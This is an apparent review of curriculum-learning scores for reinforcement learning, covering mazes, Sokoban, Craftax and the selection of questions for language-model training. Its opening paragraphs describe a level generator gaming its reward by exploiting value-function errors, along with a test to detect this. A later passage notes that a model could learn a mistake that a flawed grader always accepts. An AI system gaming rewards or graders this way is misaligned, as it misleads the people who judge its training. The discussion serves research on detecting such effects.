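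Training may also limit the problem. The value function learns from the generated levels, so if many mazes show the goal behind a wall, it should learn to predict lower returns for them. The generator's reward for such mazes would then fall. How well this works depends on whether the student can tell these mazes apart from those in which the goal really is a few steps away.

Researchers could test whether a generator is gaming its reward by recording the score, the exact regret and the value function's errors throughout training, and taking the same measurements on random mazes for comparison. If the score and the errors rose together while regret stayed flat, the generator would be exploiting the errors to raise its score. In the plain mazes, the test would require little more than a shortest-path search on each generated level.

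## Results in other environments

Rutherford and colleagues ranked learnability above the regret proxies after training agents in JaxNav, Minigrid and XLand-Minigrid. Later studies used the same scores in other environments, and the ranking only partly held. Sampling for learnability (SFL) failed almost completely in a box-pushing puzzle, and in one set of mazes, agents trained with exact regret were more robust than agents trained with learnability.

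### Key mazes and Sokoban

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* compares nine combinations of algorithm and score in three environments, with eight training runs each. The environments are the plain mazes, the mazes with a key and a locked door, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent must push every box onto a storage square. In Sokoban, the agent sees a 5-by-5 patch of squares, receives a reward only when all the boxes are in place, and can reset the level if it gets stuck. The random training levels are 9 by 9 squares, with 15 walls and one to ten boxes.

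The table gives mean solve rates on hand-designed test levels, with standard errors of 0.05 or less. MNA is maximised negative advantage, a score that is high when an agent fails after a promising start.

| Method | Score | Plain mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | none | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| SFL | learnability | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| PLR | PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
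| PLR | MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR | MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL | PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL | MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| DEGen | MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

In the plain mazes, SFL did about as well as ACCEL with positive value loss (PVL) or maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC). In the key mazes, it clearly beat random levels and prioritised level replay (PLR) with either of those proxies, but did not clearly beat ACCEL with MaxMC. These are averages, and results differed widely between individual test mazes. In one irregular key maze, SFL's agents succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts and those of ACCEL with MaxMC in 26 per cent. In another, the figures were 30 and 75 per cent.

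The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the choice of score. Moving from PLR to ACCEL raised the solve rate in the key mazes by 0.43 with MaxMC and by 0.42 with PVL. Within PLR, switching between those two scores changed the solve rate by only 0.26.

#### Why SFL fell behind in the key mazes

The DEGen paper suggests that learnability falls short in the key mazes because it uses only the final outcome of an episode. Suppose an agent solves two key mazes half the time. When it fails in the first, it just wanders around. When it fails in the second, it fetches the key and reaches the door but doesn't open it. Learnability is 0.25 for both. MNA is probably higher for the second maze, because the value function predicts a high return at the door and the failed episode returns much less.

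This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A test would need SFL's procedure with MNA as the score, or PLR with learnability. SFL and PLR also differ in how they test, store and replay levels, so the score may not fully explain the 0.16 gap between SFL and PLR with MNA. Too little computing time doesn't explain the gap, because SFL's runs took about 11 hours, longer than PLR's or ACCEL's.

#### Why Sokoban reverses the order

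Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box or storage square makes a level unsolvable. If each box and each storage square had a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable, 81 per cent of levels with one box would be solvable, but only 35 per cent of levels with five boxes and 12 per cent with ten. The DEGen paper adds that many of the solvable levels are probably hard.

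Learnability correctly gives impossible levels a score of zero. SFL's problem may be that almost all other levels also score zero at the start of training. If only 25 of 25,000 tested levels score above zero, SFL still fills its buffer of 1,000 and samples from it evenly, so the 25 useful levels get 2.5 per cent of the training on stored levels. PLR, with the settings in this comparison, weights each of its 8,000 stored levels by the reciprocal of its rank, which gives the top 25 about 40 per cent of the score-based replays. PLR can also keep a useful level for a long time, whereas SFL replaces its whole buffer every 100 updates.

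This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the results on individual levels. SFL's agents solved only two of the 20 test levels, one in 23 per cent of attempts and the other in 18 per cent, and agents trained on random levels solved none. Four of the 20 levels were not solved by any method.

The DEGen paper attributes the success of ACCEL with MaxMC to its edits. One type of edit adds or removes a box together with a storage square, so levels can get harder one box at a time. The mazes don't get harder in such steady steps, and a maze that requires the key differs abruptly from one that doesn't.

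However, editing didn't help with every score. ACCEL did better than PLR by 0.15 with MaxMC, worse by 0.15 with MNA, and about the same with PVL. The designers suggest that MaxMC may suit environments where a large share of the solvable levels are hard. That can't be the whole explanation, because MaxMC and MNA both reached 0.36 in PLR, which draws its levels from the same random generator. The advantage of MaxMC must therefore depend on how it interacts with the edits.

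All methods kept the learning settings from the maze experiments, so a separate search for Sokoban might change the order.

### Learnability for graded returns

Rutherford and colleagues' definition of learnability requires a success rate, but many environments give graded returns. In Craftax, a survival game, the agent earns rewards for many achievements, and no single goal counts as solving a level.

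Monette and colleagues extend the score to graded returns in deterministic environments. The agent makes several attempts at each level, and the level's score is

s = σ_level × N(μ_level | μ, σ²).

Here σ_level and μ_level are the standard deviation and mean of the returns on that level. N is the height of a normal curve at μ_level. The curve's mean μ and variance σ² are the mean and variance of the level means across the whole buffer.

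Rutherford and colleagues had suggested the simplest extension, which would use only the spread of returns. Monette and colleagues found that in several environments the spread is also high on levels where the agent does very badly. The bell curve lowers the scores of levels that are unusually hard or easy for the current agent.

For example, suppose the average return in the buffer is 10 and the level means have a standard deviation of 2:

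| Level | Mean return | Spread of returns | Height of the curve | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 10 | 3 | 0.199 | 0.60 |
| Very hard | 6 | 4 | 0.027 | 0.11 |
| Very easy | 14 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.03 |

The spread alone would rank the very hard level first.

When returns are 0 or 1, the generalised score becomes √(p(1 − p)) times the bell curve, not p(1 − p) as its name suggests. The curve's centre follows the buffer's average success rate. If that average is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a level solved half the time scores 0.13 and one solved 95 per cent of the time scores 0.42. In a buffer of mostly mastered levels, the score can therefore favour nearly mastered levels, the weakness that Rutherford and colleagues found in PVL and MaxMC.

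Monette and colleagues checked the score in Minigrid by testing an agent, a quarter of the way through an SFL training run, on 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each. A curve fitted to the results was highest for levels of intermediate difficulty, so the problem did not arise for that agent, but a fully trained agent masters more of the random levels. Like learnability, the formula is also weak on levels decided by chance.

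#### Results in Craftax

Monette and colleagues used the score in SFL and in NCC, their algorithm that learns a probability for each stored level. Over ten seeds, the two methods performed about equally well, and both outperformed PLR with MaxMC, the strongest earlier curriculum in Craftax. The researchers attribute the similarity to both methods' emphasis on levels with high learnability.

The result extends the case for learnability to a much richer environment, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the score, since both winning methods also differ from PLR in other ways. They also took more computing time, averaging 5.6 hours per run for NCC and 4.5 hours for SFL, against 3.4 hours for PLR. The Craftax results don't measure transfer to unfamiliar kinds of level, because the test levels come from the same distribution as the random training levels. NCC did better in Craftax with a fixed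 set of levels than with one that it kept refreshing, and Monette and colleagues suggest that refreshing may be unnecessary where good levels are common.

#### The guarantees that learnability gives up

NCC has a convergence proof, which the earlier minimax-regret methods lack. Monette and colleagues prove that if the teacher learns much faster than the student, training will at some point produce an approximately stationary policy, meaning one that small changes barely improve against the teacher's best response. The bound on the number of iterations includes a term proportional to 1/ε⁴, where ε is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance can multiply the bound by 16.

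The proof requires a score that falls by exactly as much as the student's return rises. Regret meets this requirement because the best possible return on a level is fixed. Learnability can rise along with the student's return. When the student's success rate on a level rises from 0.2 to 0.4, learnability rises from 0.16 to 0.24, so the student and the teacher both gain. The game is then not zero-sum, and the theorem doesn't apply. Monette and colleagues leave this case to future work and point out that PLR and SFL have no convergence guarantee either.

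The theorem does not cover the practical version of NCC, even when it uses regret. That version trains the student with PPO, uses a different optimiser from the one in the proof, and often changes the set of levels during training. The proof also requires a positive weight on the entropy term that keeps the teacher's choices varied, but the listed weight for XLand-Minigrid is zero. The lack of a guarantee for learnability therefore matters less in practice than in theory.

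#### Exact regret in Minigrid

The same study contains evidence in favour of regret. In Minigrid, where exact regret is available, Monette and colleagues ran NCC with regret and with learnability. On the worst levels in the conditional value at risk (CVaR) test, agents trained on regret were much more robust than agents trained with any other method, including NCC with learnability. The researchers suggest that the zero-sum game may ultimately lead to more robust policies, even if learnability helps the agent learn.

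This result is stronger than that of Rutherford and colleagues' oracle, which only matched SFL in JaxNav. It also compares the two targets more directly, because both versions use the same algorithm, although with different teacher settings. But exact regret didn't help every algorithm. Monette and colleagues also tried it in PLR and saw no improvement over MaxMC. If PLR can't benefit from exact regret in Minigrid, the poor proxy isn't the only thing limiting its performance.

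### TRACED

*TRACED* (ICLR 2026) tries to improve the regret proxy instead of replacing it. It uses ACCEL with a new score, which adds to PVL an error in predicting what the agent will see next and an estimate of how much training on one level helps with others.

For the first addition, a recurrent neural network predicts the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action. The average error over an episode is the transition-prediction loss, and a level's difficulty is

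difficulty = PVL + α × transition-prediction loss.

TRACED treats errors in the model of the environment as a missing part of the regret estimate. The rationale is that PVL only measures errors in the value function, while regret also depends on what would have happened after a better action.

The proof that the added term tightens the estimate has a gap. It shows that the part of regret linked to the model's mistakes is at most c times the transition-prediction loss, for some constant c, but then uses this upper bound as the actual amount. If the actual amount is zero, adding c times the loss makes the estimate worse.

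The prediction loss can also be high when regret is zero, because an agent that always takes the shortest route through a maze still sees new walls at every corner, which the network may fail to predict. The loss term may therefore act as a bonus for complicated levels. The number of walls and the length of the shortest path both grew much faster when TRACED added the term to ACCEL, which is consistent with this explanation.

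#### Co-learnability

The other addition, co-learnability, is the average fall in difficulty across the levels that the agent replays in the next step:

co-learnability of level i at step k = average over the replayed levels j of [difficulty of j at step k − difficulty of j at step k + 1].

Suppose the agent trains on level i and then replays four levels. Their stored difficulties were 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15, and their new ones are 0.22, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.17. Difficulty fell by 0.03 on average, and this average becomes the co-learnability of level i. The method adds β times this number to the level's difficulty, ranks the levels by the total and replays the highest-ranked ones most often.

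This takes almost no extra computation and addresses a gap, since neither PVL nor p(1 − p) accounts for transfer. But it is a crude measure of what level i taught the agent. The formula does not separate the effect of level i from that of the other levels in the same training batch, so all of them get the same credit. The stored difficulty of a replayed level may also be many updates old, in which case the change includes progress from other training.

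TRACED tests whether a level's co-learnability persists between training steps by copying the agent during training and having the copy replay the same levels in the next step. Co-learnability in one step had a correlation of 0.40 with co-learnability in the next, and a rank correlation of 0.20. These correlations are weak, but they indicate that the measure is not pure noise.

#### Results and ablations

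After 10,000 updates, agents trained with TRACED solved 66 per cent of attempts on 12 held-out mazes, averaged over ten seeds. The figure was 54 per cent for ACCEL, 45 per cent for Robust PLR and 23 per cent for random levels. After 20,000 updates, Robust PLR reached 65 per cent and ACCEL 60 per cent. In a task where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, TRACED's mean return over six terrains was 90 after 10,000 updates. ACCEL's was 50 after 10,000 updates and 63 after 20,000.

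These results show faster learning, but not a better final agent. The TRACED paper reports no results for its method at 20,000 updates. Its experiments stop at 10,000 because the solve rates of both TRACED and ACCEL fluctuated after peaking in a single longer run.

They also trained versions with one addition removed. For the mazes, they report two sets of ablations, one that removes a component and one that sets its weight to zero. The two should be equivalent.

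| Version | Mazes, component removed | Mazes, weight set to zero | Robot, mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.49 | not given | 50 |
| Without transition-prediction loss | 0.40 | 0.60 | 62 |
| Without co-learnability | 0.65 | 0.50 | 78 |
| Both additions | 0.70 | 0.70 | 90 |

The full method has the highest average in every column, but the two sets of maze results differ on which addition matters more. In one set, co-learnability makes the results worse unless it is combined with the prediction loss. In the other, the agent does better with co-learnability alone than with the prediction loss alone. The standard errors in the second set are about 0.1, so chance could explain much of the difference. In the robot task, the gap between the full method and the version without co-learnability is smaller than the standard error of either.

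Giving the prediction loss 100 times its usual weight lowered the solve rate in the mazes to 0.07, below the 0.23 reached with random levels and no curriculum in the main experiment. The loss is therefore useful only as a small correction to PVL.

### Independent comparisons

The TRACED paper also compares its method with SFL in the multi-robot version of JaxNav, using the CVaR test of Rutherford and colleagues. TRACED did better than Robust PLR at every risk level and about as well as SFL, even though it runs no separate tests to measure success rates.

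The comparison supports the 2024 ranking in one respect, since it implies that SFL beat Robust PLR when another team ran the experiment. It also suggests that a modified regret proxy can match learnability in an environment where learnability had one of its clearest advantages. But it used only three seeds and 4,550 training updates, a fifth of the original length. With longer training, SFL might have pulled ahead, or the other methods might have caught up.

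In *TABX*, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) use their battle simulator to compare random levels, PLR, Robust PLR, ACCEL and SFL with five seeds. A team of agents fights scripted opponents, and each agent sees only a fan-shaped area in front of it. Levels can vary in the units' abilities, such as speed and attack range, and in the terrain, which includes swamps that slow units down and bushes that hide them.

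The agents in this comparison learn with MAPPO, a version of PPO whose value network can use information about the whole battlefield during training. This makes TABX useful for testing whether partial observation makes the regret proxies unreliable, as Rutherford and colleagues suspect. If PVL and MaxMC still ranked levels badly when the value network had full information, partial observation could not be the main cause. However, more information doesn't guarantee better learning. In Lee and colleagues' separate tests on eight fixed scenarios, a version without the shared value network won more often in three.

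*Dreaming in Code* adopts PLR's replay rule, but adopting a method is weaker evidence than a comparison because it doesn't show that the scores identify the best levels.

#### The Oxford group

Counting the original 2024 SFL paper, this section covers five studies that compare SFL with PLR. The SFL, NCC and DEGen papers come from the same group at the University of Oxford, and Jakob Foerster is an author of all three. Alexander Rutherford and Michael Beukman worked on SFL and NCC, and Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes worked on SFL and DEGen. The TRACED and TABX papers share no authors with these three.

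Foerster also co-wrote the papers that introduced PVL, MaxMC and ACCEL, and some of the worst results for SFL come from the DEGen paper, so the overlap doesn't suggest that the group favours learnability. Shared software and habits are a greater risk. The DEGen experiments used the group's own code for PLR, ACCEL and SFL, and members of the group also built JaxNav and Craftax. A quirk in that code or a poor default setting could affect several studies in the same way. TRACED used an older implementation of PLR and ACCEL, by Jiang and colleagues, for its main experiments. This reduces the risk for the proxies but not for SFL.

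None of these five studies does everything that an independent replication of the 2024 ranking should do. Researchers outside the group would need to train agents with learnability, PVL and MaxMC inside the same algorithm, and tune the settings for each score with the same budget. They should include at least one environment in which most random levels are impossible, since SFL did worst there. They should also measure success rates on the selected levels, to show whether a score failed to find half-solved levels or found them but training on them did not help.

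Such a study would also need many more runs than usual. In the key mazes, SFL's standard error of 0.04 over eight runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.11 between runs. Detecting a difference of 0.05 at two standard errors would then take about 40 runs per method.

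## Learnability scores in language-model training

Since 2025, researchers have also used learnability to choose questions for training language models with reinforcement learning. A program can check the answers to these questions, which include mathematics problems with a known result and coding tasks with tests. Each question serves as a level, and each answer the model writes is an attempt that earns 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not.

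Regret is easy to estimate in this setting. If the checker is reliable, a perfect model would get every question right, so the regret is 1 − p, where p is the model's success rate. According to Foster and colleagues, the developers of the language model Kimi k1.5 sampled questions in proportion to 1 − p. That rule gives the most weight to questions the model never solves, and the model learns nothing from those under the usual training algorithms. Most of these algorithms have no value function, which positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo require. The studies below compare learnability with random selection and with other rules based on success rates, so they can't show whether it beats the regret proxies.

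### When every answer gets the same reward

The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and GRPO compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the update. RLOO, a simpler algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average of the others, also gives zero advantages in both cases.

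Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, measured how often a model can fail every attempt at a question. They drew 1,000 questions from a set of 17,000 mathematics problems and had two versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Math answer each one 50 times. The 1.5-billion-parameter version never solved 34 per cent of the questions, and the 7-billion-parameter version never solved 26 per cent. Writing the answers took about twice as long as updating the model, so groups of answers with identical results, which are useless for training, used up a large part of the computation. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops these groups, but only after the model has written all the answers.

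### LILO

Foster and colleagues released the first version of their paper in February 2025 and later named the method LILO. Sampling for learnability (SFL) inspired it, and Jakob Foerster worked on both. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw four times as many random questions as the training batch needs.
2. Have the model answer each one eight times, and compute p(1 − p).
3. Train on the quarter with the highest scores.

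Unlike SFL, LILO doesn't mix in random questions or keep a buffer. Foster and colleagues found that training repeatedly on the same stored questions led to massive overfitting.

LILO was added to three algorithms, with the other settings unchanged. VinePPO, a version of PPO, estimates values by sampling many extra answers instead of training a value network. GSM8K contains school arithmetic, MATH contains competition problems, and ORZ57K is a mixture of 57,000 questions. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The speed-up is based on the number of training steps needed to reach the original algorithm's best test accuracy.

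| Algorithm | Training questions | Speed-up in steps | Final test accuracy without LILO | With LILO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 2.5 | 19.1% | 21.8% |
| PPO | GSM8K | 1.9 | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| VinePPO | MATH | 3.2 | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 3.3 | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 1.5 | 35.5% | 37.1% |

The headline claim that LILO reaches higher accuracy in a third of the training steps holds only for VinePPO, and final accuracy rises by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points.

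Counting steps also overstates LILO's advantage, because each step takes longer. With PPO, writing the answers took 20 seconds per step without LILO and 80 seconds with it, while the update took 200 seconds in both cases. LILO therefore needed 2.5 times fewer steps on MATH but saved only about half the time. The result would be worse for models that write long answers. If writing took twice as long as updating, as Zhang and colleagues measured, quadrupling the writing time would make each step three times as long, and LILO would be slower than PPO. Foster and colleagues reply that large training runs already use hundreds of answers per question, so eight more for each candidate add little. Zeng, Sun and colleagues argue more broadly in *CurES* that filters which keep only a narrow range of questions waste a lot of computation.

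LILO also ran short of suitable questions. On GSM8K, the model reached nearly 95 per cent accuracy on the training questions, and Foster and colleagues had to double the number of candidates to find enough that it solved inconsistently. Test accuracy stayed below 60 per cent, and LILO did not change the ratio between training and test accuracy.

In another experiment, they started from Oat-Zero-1.5B, a model already trained extensively with reinforcement learning. LILO still found many questions with high learnability, but accuracy barely improved. They suggest that the model may have lacked capacity, overfitted, or forgotten old questions as it learned new ones. This fits their theorem, in which learnability only sets an upper limit on the possible improvement.

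#### What GRPO does to the theory

That theorem applies least well to GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)), cancels the learnability term, and Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the bound then no longer depends on it. *Goldilocks RL* gives a more exact result for the length of GRPO's gradient on one question:

length = √(p(1 − p)) × D,

where D is the distance between the average gradient of the correct answers and that of the wrong ones. D differs between questions, so the first factor doesn't determine the result alone. In the simplest case, in which a single parameter controls the success rate, D is constant. A question that the model solves 10 per cent of the time then gives a gradient 60 per cent as long as a half-solved question does, compared with 36 per cent without the division. GRPO therefore has less to gain from finding questions with p close to one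 half, although it still gains from avoiding those near 0 or 1.

### Screening questions cheaply

Zhang and colleagues aimed to save the time that LILO spends on writing answers to questions it then rejects. Their method, SPEED, works in two phases:

1. The model writes a few answers to each question, usually four to eight.
2. If all of them are correct or all are wrong, SPEED drops the question. Otherwise the model writes the rest, for a total of 24, and trains on all of them.

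To save more time, the software combines the second phase for one batch with the first phase for the next. With four answers in the first phase, a rejected question uses a sixth as many answers as a full group.

SPEED keeps a question if the model's sampled answers include both right and wrong ones, and it doesn't rank the questions that pass. This test still works much like a learnability score. A question the model solves with probability p passes a test of n answers with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ, which for two answers is 2p(1 − p). With four answers, a question with p = 0.5 passes 88 per cent of the time and one with p = 0.1 passes 34 per cent. With eight, the figures are 99 and 57 per cent, so a longer test lets in more very hard and very easy questions. Zhang and colleagues tried four, six and eight answers and found that longer tests produced smaller gradients and slower learning.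 SFL, by contrast, benefits from more attempts because it ranks levels by their estimated scores.

#### The signal-to-noise ratio

The theory behind SPEED concerns how reliable an update is. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the variance of the gradient estimate. When it is small, random variation between answers swamps the useful direction. For N answers per question, with N at least 3 and p below 1/4 or above 3/4, Zhang and colleagues prove that

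signal-to-noise ratio < 4N × p(1 − p).

The SPEED paper concludes that the best curricula must prioritise questions of intermediate difficulty. Its theorem doesn't cover success rates between 1/4 and 3/4, so it can't show that one half is best. With 24 answers, the bound falls below 1 only when the success rate is below about 1 per cent or above about 99 per cent. The theorem does give a good reason to reject questions at the extremes, which are the only ones SPEED rejects.

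The SPEED paper also proves that combining SPEED with RLOO doesn't change the goal of training. Screening changes the weight of each question, but the best possible outcome is still a perfect success rate on all of them.

#### Training time

Zhang and colleagues measured the hours of training needed to reach a target accuracy on four benchmarks, with two model sizes, three sets of training questions, and RLOO or DAPO as the algorithm. Training with SPEED was faster in every case where the runs with and without it both reached the target, by factors of 1.1 to 6.1 and by 3.3 on average. For example, the larger model reached 45 per cent accuracy on held-out questions in 3.6 hours with SPEED and 13.5 hours without it.

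SPEED's average speed-up over DAPO was about threefold, which is hard to explain by earlier rejection alone. If half of all questions give identical results over 24 answers and a third pass SPEED's four-answer test, DAPO needs 48 answers for each question it trains on and SPEED needs 32. That saves a third of the time spent generating answers. Most of a threefold gain would have to come from better questions, which is plausible because the test favours questions the model solves about half the time.

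These numbers are provisional. According to a note dated 5 September 2025 at the top of the paper, an issue is under investigation and "results and conclusions may change".

### Predicting difficulty from the question

LILO and SPEED can reject a question only after the model has answered it. Other methods, such as MoPPS, record past results for each question, which helps only if the same questions come up repeatedly. Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL) trains a small language model to predict the success rate from the text of the question, then selects questions with a predicted rate near one half. The prediction takes almost no compute compared with generating answers and works for questions the model has never seen.

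#### A mixture that averages one half

*Goldilocks RL* criticizes methods like PCL. When questions look alike to the predictor, it can do no better than predict their average success rate, as the value network does for look-alike mazes. A prediction of one half can therefore describe a group in which no question has a success rate of one half.

Suppose that m is the average success rate of such a group and τ² is the variance of the success rates within it. The average learnability of the questions is

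m(1 − m) − τ².

A method that uses only m overestimates the learnability by τ². Here are four invented groups, with 16 answers per question:

| Questions that look alike to the predictor | Average success rate | Average learnability | Chance that all 16 results are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.003% |
| Half have p = 0.1, half have p = 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 19% |
| Half have p = 0, half have p = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
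| All have p = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.3% |

PCL would choose the third group, from which the model learns nothing, over the fourth.

For each place in the batch, Goldilocks draws eight random questions, and a small network with 0.6 billion parameters predicts the standard deviation of the rewards for each, rather than the success rate. Goldilocks takes the question with the highest prediction 80 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. The language model then answers the question 16 times, and the measured standard deviation becomes a training example for the network. A perfect predictor would give a score of zero to any question that the model always or never gets right. The chance that the 16 answers include both right and wrong ones is at least twice the expected standard deviation, so a prediction of 0.3, if accurate, guarantees mixed results at least 60 per cent of the time.

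#### Results

The main test used OpenMathReasoning, which has more than three million questions, and a second test used Polaris, which has about 50,000. All methods had eight GPUs, but Goldilocks and PCL had to use one of them for their predictor. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on 5,000 held-out questions after GRPO training on randomly chosen questions and on questions chosen by each method.

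| Model | OpenMathReasoning: random | PCL | Goldilocks | Polaris: random | PCL | MoPPS | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0 | 14.5 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 18.7 | 20.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 37.5 | 44.6 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 31.0 | 31.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 40.1 | 38.4 | 44.3 | 21.4 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 36.0 |

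On the large set, Goldilocks gained 2.7 to 4.3 points over random selection and reached random selection's final accuracy in 28 to 64 per cent fewer steps. Over four seeds with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gain averaged 4.1 points, with a standard deviation between runs of at most 0.6. Two of the gains on Polaris were under one point, so they may be noise. MoPPS did best with Qwen2.5-7B on Polaris, where questions recur often enough for a record of past results to be useful.

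PCL did worse than random selection in seven of the ten comparisons, as expected from the argument about mixtures. In training records for Qwen2.5-7B, which support the argument more directly, PCL kept the average reward closer to one half than Goldilocks did, but Goldilocks produced far fewer groups with identical results. An average near one half is therefore weak evidence by itself that questions are well chosen, although Zhang and colleagues cite it as a sign of this. SPEED's test does, however, exclude mixtures of always-solved and never-solved questions.

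Drawing 16 or 32 candidates instead of eight gave slightly lower accuracy, so stronger selection by the predicted score didn't help. All the experiments were on mathematics and used models of at most 7 billion parameters.

Selection by reward variance doesn't always help. Cai and Sugiyama (2026), in *VI-CuRL*, compared their own method with VCRL, which selects this way. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a rule-based checker, VCRL averaged 31.1 per cent over six benchmarks, compared with 31.6 for training without a curriculum, a difference within the margin of error. Cai and Sugiyama were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune VCRL well, but the comparison is a useful check on the gains that the developers of these methods report.

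### Graders that make mistakes

So far the checker has always been right. Real ones make two kinds of mistake. A set of tests may miss a bug and accept a wrong program, or a strict comparison may reject a correct answer in an unusual format. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse both. If FP is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and FN is the share of correct answers that it rejects, they define

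J = 1 − FP − FN.

A perfect grader has J = 1, and one that marks at random has J = 0. The pass rate that a curriculum observes is q = FP + J × p, where p is the true success rate. In a simplified model of GRPO with two kinds of answer, right and wrong, the success rate on a question rises at a speed proportional to

J × [p(1 − p)]² / √(q(1 − q)).

As long as J is positive, reward errors slow learning but don't change the final result. At J = 0 learning stops, and below 0 the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python. Its accuracy on held-out tasks rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

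According to the formula, questions teach fastest at p = 0.5 if the grader is perfect or its two error rates are equal. This peak moves above 0.5 if the grader accepts wrong answers more often than it rejects correct ones, and below 0.5 in the opposite case. The shift is small, but the peak of the learnability score moves the other way, because the score is highest at q = 0.5. The table applies the formula to a grader that never rejects a correct answer.

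| Wrong answers accepted | True success rate with the fastest learning | True success rate with the highest learnability score | Learning speed there, relative to the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.38 | 86% |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.17 | 28% |

Wrongly accepted answers do more harm on questions that the model never solves. With FP = 0.2, such a question has an observed learnability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, even if it is impossible. Learnability therefore no longer screens out impossible tasks as it did in the mazes, where they reliably scored zero. Training on a question the model never solves can only reinforce wrong answers that the grader accepted.

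The analysis treats all wrong answers as equally likely to pass. A real grader may accept one kind of mistake every time, and the model could learn to make that mistake. The question would then look mastered, with an observed learnability of zero.

### When the pool runs out of useful questions

A question that the model can't solve today may be useful later. *Goldilocks RL* and LILO return to such questions once the model starts to solve them, but some developers deliberately add questions that the model still fails. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes training a model to repair software. Training began with 1,200 problems that the model had solved at least once in 16 attempts. Every 100 steps, the developers added 500 problems that the current model had failed in all 16 attempts. The model could already solve some of these occasionally, since a model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.05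 fails all 16 attempts 44 per cent of the time.

Selection can only work with what the pool contains, and Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, examine what happens when little of it is useful. Their questions come from programs that generate puzzles, with settings for difficulty such as the number of dice in a probability problem. Most of the curricula they compared chose from a fixed list of settings:

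- Uniform selection ignores the model's results.
- PLR favours settings with high regret, which they estimate for each question as 1 − p if the model solved it at least once and 0 otherwise.
- SEC uses the average size of the GRPO advantages.
- ACE-GRPO uses a score called learnability potential.

Frontier learning uses the same regret score as PLR, but it also adds new settings during training, mostly by slightly changing existing ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out settings, averaged over four seeds.

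| Task | Model | Uniform | PLR | SEC | ACE-GRPO | Frontier learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzle) | Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.2 | 44.3 | 40.1 | not given | 50.9 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.2-3B | 25.3 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 31.4 | 39.2 |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 39.5 | 41.1 | 34.3 | not given | 45.2 |
| Decimal arithmetic | Qwen3-4B-Base | 28.0 | 27.5 | 29.1 | not given | 34.7 |
| Dice probabilities | Qwen3-4B-Base | 31.9 | 31.2 | 33.3 | 33.2 | 71.8 |
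| Largest island in a grid | Olmo3-7B | 45.3 | 52.0 | 48.3 | 45.3 | 73.7 |

On the fixed list, PLR beat uniform selection by less than two points on average, and on the dice problems no score gained more than 1.4 points. In the dice experiments, the methods with a fixed list stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps and finished below 5.5 per cent on the hard settings. The gains were small because these methods had few partly solved questions left to choose from, so a better score could hardly have helped. Goldilocks had more to choose from, with a pool of three million questions.

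The regret score did seem to matter once the pool could grow. Accuracy on the dice problems reached 62.5 per cent when small changes were made to settings chosen by regret, and 47.1 per cent when the settings were chosen uniformly. The score may not explain the whole gap, because the uniform version also changed settings at a constant rate, whereas the regret version concentrated on those that the model partly solved. Faro and colleagues did not include LILO, SPEED or Goldilocks in these comparisons.
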